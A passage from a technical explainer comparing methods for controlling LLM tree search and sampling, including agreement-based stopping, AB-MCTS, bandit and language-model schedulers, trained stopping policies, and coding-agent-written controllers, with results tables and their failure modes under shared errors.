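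SEAG also has a rule for stopping the tree search. It adds up the rewards of all paths that end in the same answer, giving more weight to steps that the model proposed more often, and stops when one answer's total reaches a threshold. The rewards come partly from the model's assessment of its own steps. If the rewards are positive, an answer's total can only rise, so a wrong answer that keeps coming up can eventually end the search.

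### When all the samples share an error

Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, so it is useful only if the model gives correct answers more consistently than wrong ones. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote will be wrong 75% of the time with 11 samples and 98% with 101. If it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer in 60% of cases, and SEAG's gate will then accept it without a search.

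The same can happen with a single step. In the Countdown puzzle with a target of 75, a model biased towards results close to the target may never propose the correct first step, 60 + 96 = 156, however many samples the program takes. If enough samples agree on another step, Chain-in-Tree takes it and keeps no alternatives, which prunes the correct branch.

An agreement rule worsens the lack of variety that Li and Tao observed in models' proposals, because it doesn't branch when samples are similar. Branching unnecessarily does less harm, because it only uses more tokens. This can happen when samples disagree but none of them is wrong, as in the four-number puzzle with a target of 50, where both 39 + 13 and 66 ÷ 33 are good first steps.

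### Widening or deepening with a score

When a program can score each complete answer, it can decide where to search next without asking the model. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS). Each node in the tree is a complete answer with a score from 0 to 1. If the answer is code, for example, the score can be the share of public tests it passes. The search can go wider by generating another answer from the same starting point, or deeper by using feedback to refine an existing one.

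The choice relies on Thompson sampling. For each option, the program keeps a probability distribution over the score it might produce. It draws one random value from each distribution and follows the highest. An option with a high average usually wins, but one with few results has a wide distribution and sometimes wins too. In the simpler of the method's two variants, each round works as follows:

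1. Starting at the root, the program draws one value for "new answer" and one for "continue".
2. If "new answer" has the higher value, the model writes another answer from that point.
3. If "continue" has the higher value, the program chooses among the existing answers below by another set of draws. It moves to that answer and draws again, or has the model refine it if nothing lies beneath it yet.
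4. An outside program scores the result, and the score updates the distributions along the path back to the root.

With scores between 0 and 1, the method can use a Beta distribution, which has two parameters:

α = 0.5 + sum of the scores

β = 0.5 + sum of (1 − score)

The average is α / (α + β). Suppose the model has written three answers from the root, which scored 0.8, 0 and 0.2. It has then refined the best one twice, and the refinements scored 0.9 and 0.7. "New answer" has α = 1.5 and β = 2.5, for an average of 0.38, and "Continue" has α = 2.1 and β = 0.9, for an average of 0.70. The program will go wider about 16% of the time. If the two refinements had scored only 0.3 and 0.1, it would go wider about 61% of the time.

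The other variant fits a statistical model in which each answer has its own underlying quality and the quality of its refinements varies around that level. It then uses the spread between existing answers to estimate how good a new one might be.

Misaki and colleagues tested both variants on programming contest problems, with up to 128 model calls per problem for GPT-4o and 512 for DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, the variants solved more problems than repeated sampling or ordinary Monte Carlo tree search at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed about equally at small budgets, and the variants took a clear lead only beyond 64 calls. On three machine-learning competitions, the variants generally beat repeated sampling at large budgets, although one variant finished slightly behind in one competition.

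None of the comparisons used a language model as the controller, so they don't show whether the rule chooses better than a model would. The method also needs a reliable score, which Misaki and colleagues list as a limitation. A program that passes the public tests for the wrong reasons gets more refinements, as an overrated branch does in other searches. The rule also doesn't decide when to stop, because the search runs for a fixed number of calls.

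### A bandit rule against a language model

*R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a direct comparison from finance, using a system that develops stock-trading strategies in rounds. In each round, it works either on factors, which are signals calculated from market data, or on the model that turns them into forecasts. A scheduler makes this choice, which resembles the one BRED leaves to a language model but has only two options.

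Their scheduler is a bandit rule that also uses Thompson sampling. It reads eight measures of the current strategy's performance and keeps a separate statistical estimate for each option of how those measures relate to the reward. It draws from both estimates, chooses the option with the higher expected reward, and updates that option's estimate after seeing the result. Li and colleagues compared it with a language model and with random choice, using OpenAI's o3-mini and 12 hours of running time for each:

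| Scheduler | Rounds completed | Valid rounds | Improvements accepted | Annual return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 | 19 | 7 | 8.97% |
| Language model | 33 | 20 | 5 | 10.09% |
| Bandit rule | 44 | 24 | 8 | 14.21% |

The bandit rule produced the best strategy, and its forecasts correlated best with actual returns (0.053, against 0.048 for the language model and 0.045 for random choice). But the table doesn't show that it chose better from round to round. It improved the strategy in 18% of its rounds, compared with 21% for random choice and 15% for the language model. It had the most accepted improvements because it completed a third more rounds.

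Li and colleagues say the language model completed fewer rounds because it needs extra model calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because random choice needs no such calls and also completed 33 rounds. Perhaps the bandit rule favoured the option whose experiments finish faster. Each scheduler also has only one result, so a gap of eight improvements to five could easily be chance.

*GoAnt* (2026) reports the opposite result in another search for trading signals. Its scheduler, the Queen, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for the job by distillation, meaning on another system's outputs. The alternatives include a fixed rotation and a UCB bandit, which, like PUCT, adds an exploration bonus to each option's average. Another, the Mock-Queen, receives the same information as the Queen at the same decision points but lacks its learned reasoning. The table gives quality-weighted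 scores in two settings, followed by the number of cells each search filled, where each cell stands for a different type of solution.

| Scheduler | PV setting | L2 setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 34.9 / 103 | 38.1 / 112 |
| Mock-Queen | 35.6 / 105 | 39.0 / 114 |
| UCB bandit | 38.4 / 88 | 42.0 / 94 |
| Queen | 41.8 / 118 | 47.6 / 131 |

The experiments with LLM-First Search lacked a control like the Mock-Queen. The Mock-Queen did hardly better than the fixed rotation, so the Queen's advantage must come mostly from what it learned. The bandit had the second-highest score but filled the fewest cells, which suggests it concentrated on a few productive directions.

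The two studies don't contradict each other, because the first asked a general model to choose between two options without training it for the task, while the second used a much smaller model trained as a scheduler. Both studies concern trading, so neither shows how well a scheduler would work outside trading.

### Training the decisions

Other methods more directly train the decisions to switch paths or stop. Policy-Guided Tree Search (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses whether to expand the current path, branch, backtrack or stop. The reward has to account for the computation used in searching, or the agent may learn to search for too long.

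CaRT, also from 2025, trains only the stopping decision. Its examples are pairs of nearly identical histories, one in which the model has enough information to stop and one in which a small change means that it doesn't. The model also learns to explain the decision.

If both histories in a pair have the same length, a model can't learn the right answers by counting steps, so the training shouldn't teach it to wait for a deadline, as many agents did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The pairs must still resemble the histories the model will get later, and someone has to know which histories contain enough information, which is easier for a mathematics problem with a known answer than for open-ended research.

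### Letting a coding agent write the controller

A language model can also design the controller in advance, so that code makes the decisions during the search. In *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), the coding agent Claude Code writes these controllers. A controller can start a new solution, extend an existing one by 500 tokens, check the answer it currently points to, drop it, or stop and answer.

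The researchers first generated 128 solutions per problem and recorded the intermediate answers, so that they could test any controller on the stored text without calling the model again. Over five rounds, Claude Code read the earlier controllers' code, results and decision logs, and wrote a better controller. These rounds took 160 minutes and cost about $40, not counting the generation of the solutions.

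The researchers allowed each program only one adjustable setting, from which it calculates all its thresholds. Without this restriction, Claude Code produced a controller that stopped and pruned far too early. Average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0%, and token use fell by 84%. When they withheld the decision logs, accuracy was 51.6% and token use rose by 43%.

The program they selected calculates confidence from the number of finished solutions behind the two most common answers, and smooths it over time:

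smoothed confidence = (1 − a) × previous value + a × current confidence

At the most cautious setting, a is 0.3. The program stops when the smoothed confidence reaches 0.97 and isn't falling noticeably, as long as at least five solutions have finished and an initial period has passed. If confidence jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the smoothed value would pass 0.97 after ten updates, or five rounds at two updates per round. A brief cluster of identical answers therefore can't end the search. When confidence stops rising, the program starts more solutions.

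Claude Code developed the controller on AIME 2024 problems. The table gives average accuracy on two competitions it hadn't used, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, followed by thousands of tokens per problem:

| Model | Vote among 64 solutions | Sample one at a time until confident | Discovered controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.2% / 914 | 23.2% / 617 | 24.6% / 481 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.3% / 1,094 | 34.3% / 594 | 40.6% / 646 |
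| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% / 1,128 | 60.2% / 333 | 60.5% / 649 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8% / 1,196 | 62.8% / 486 | 62.7% / 711 |

Compared with the vote among 64 solutions, the controller saved 41% to 47% of the tokens without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The middle column gives a harder comparison with an older, handwritten rule, which samples complete solutions one at a time and stops when the leading answer seems secure. With the two larger models, that rule was about as accurate as the controller and used far fewer tokens. The discovered controller's clear gain in accuracy came with one model, Qwen3-1.7B, and each competition has only a few dozen problems.

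The controller did carry over to some new conditions. With a Llama-based model on HMMT 2025, it scored 27.2%, compared with 26.5% for the handwritten rule, and used slightly fewer tokens. On graduate-level science questions with Qwen3-1.7B, a token-saving setting scored 41.6% with 151,000 tokens, compared with 41.0% and 186,000. The science questions still have short answers that a program can count, as the competition problems do.

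The controller is also vulnerable to shared errors. At its most cautious setting, it extends solutions that agree with the leading answer by up to three steps per round and all others by one. It drops a solution that has disagreed for 12 rounds in a row, but always keeps at least two running. If most solutions make the same mistake, the controller gives them more tokens and may drop a correct solution before it finishes. Smoothing doesn't help, because a shared error produces stable agreement.

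### Requirements and remaining errors

| Method | What it needs | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the next step | Several samples per step and a way to group them | Follows a wrong step that most samples share |
| Agreement on answers, with SEAG's tree search | Ten full solutions, log-probabilities and the model's own scores | Accepts a wrong answer that the model gives consistently |
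| AB-MCTS | A numeric score for every complete answer | Refines answers that the score overrates |
| Bandit scheduler | A numeric reward, a fixed list of options and enough rounds to learn from | Favours whatever the reward overrates, and learns slowly when rounds are few |
| Trained controller | Training runs, with rewards or labelled decisions | May decide badly on tasks unlike those in training |
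| Discovered program | Stored solutions with known answers, and a coding agent | Stops on shared errors if it relies on agreement |

These requirements rule out some methods. Many commercial models don't give developers token probabilities, which is why Li replaced a score based on them with a direct rating in the BlocksWorld test. Document search often has no numeric reward until someone checks the final answer, so AB-MCTS and bandit rules get little feedback during the search. Developers can still check whether samples agree, but if every sample is based on the same misleading document, they will probably all give the same wrong answer.
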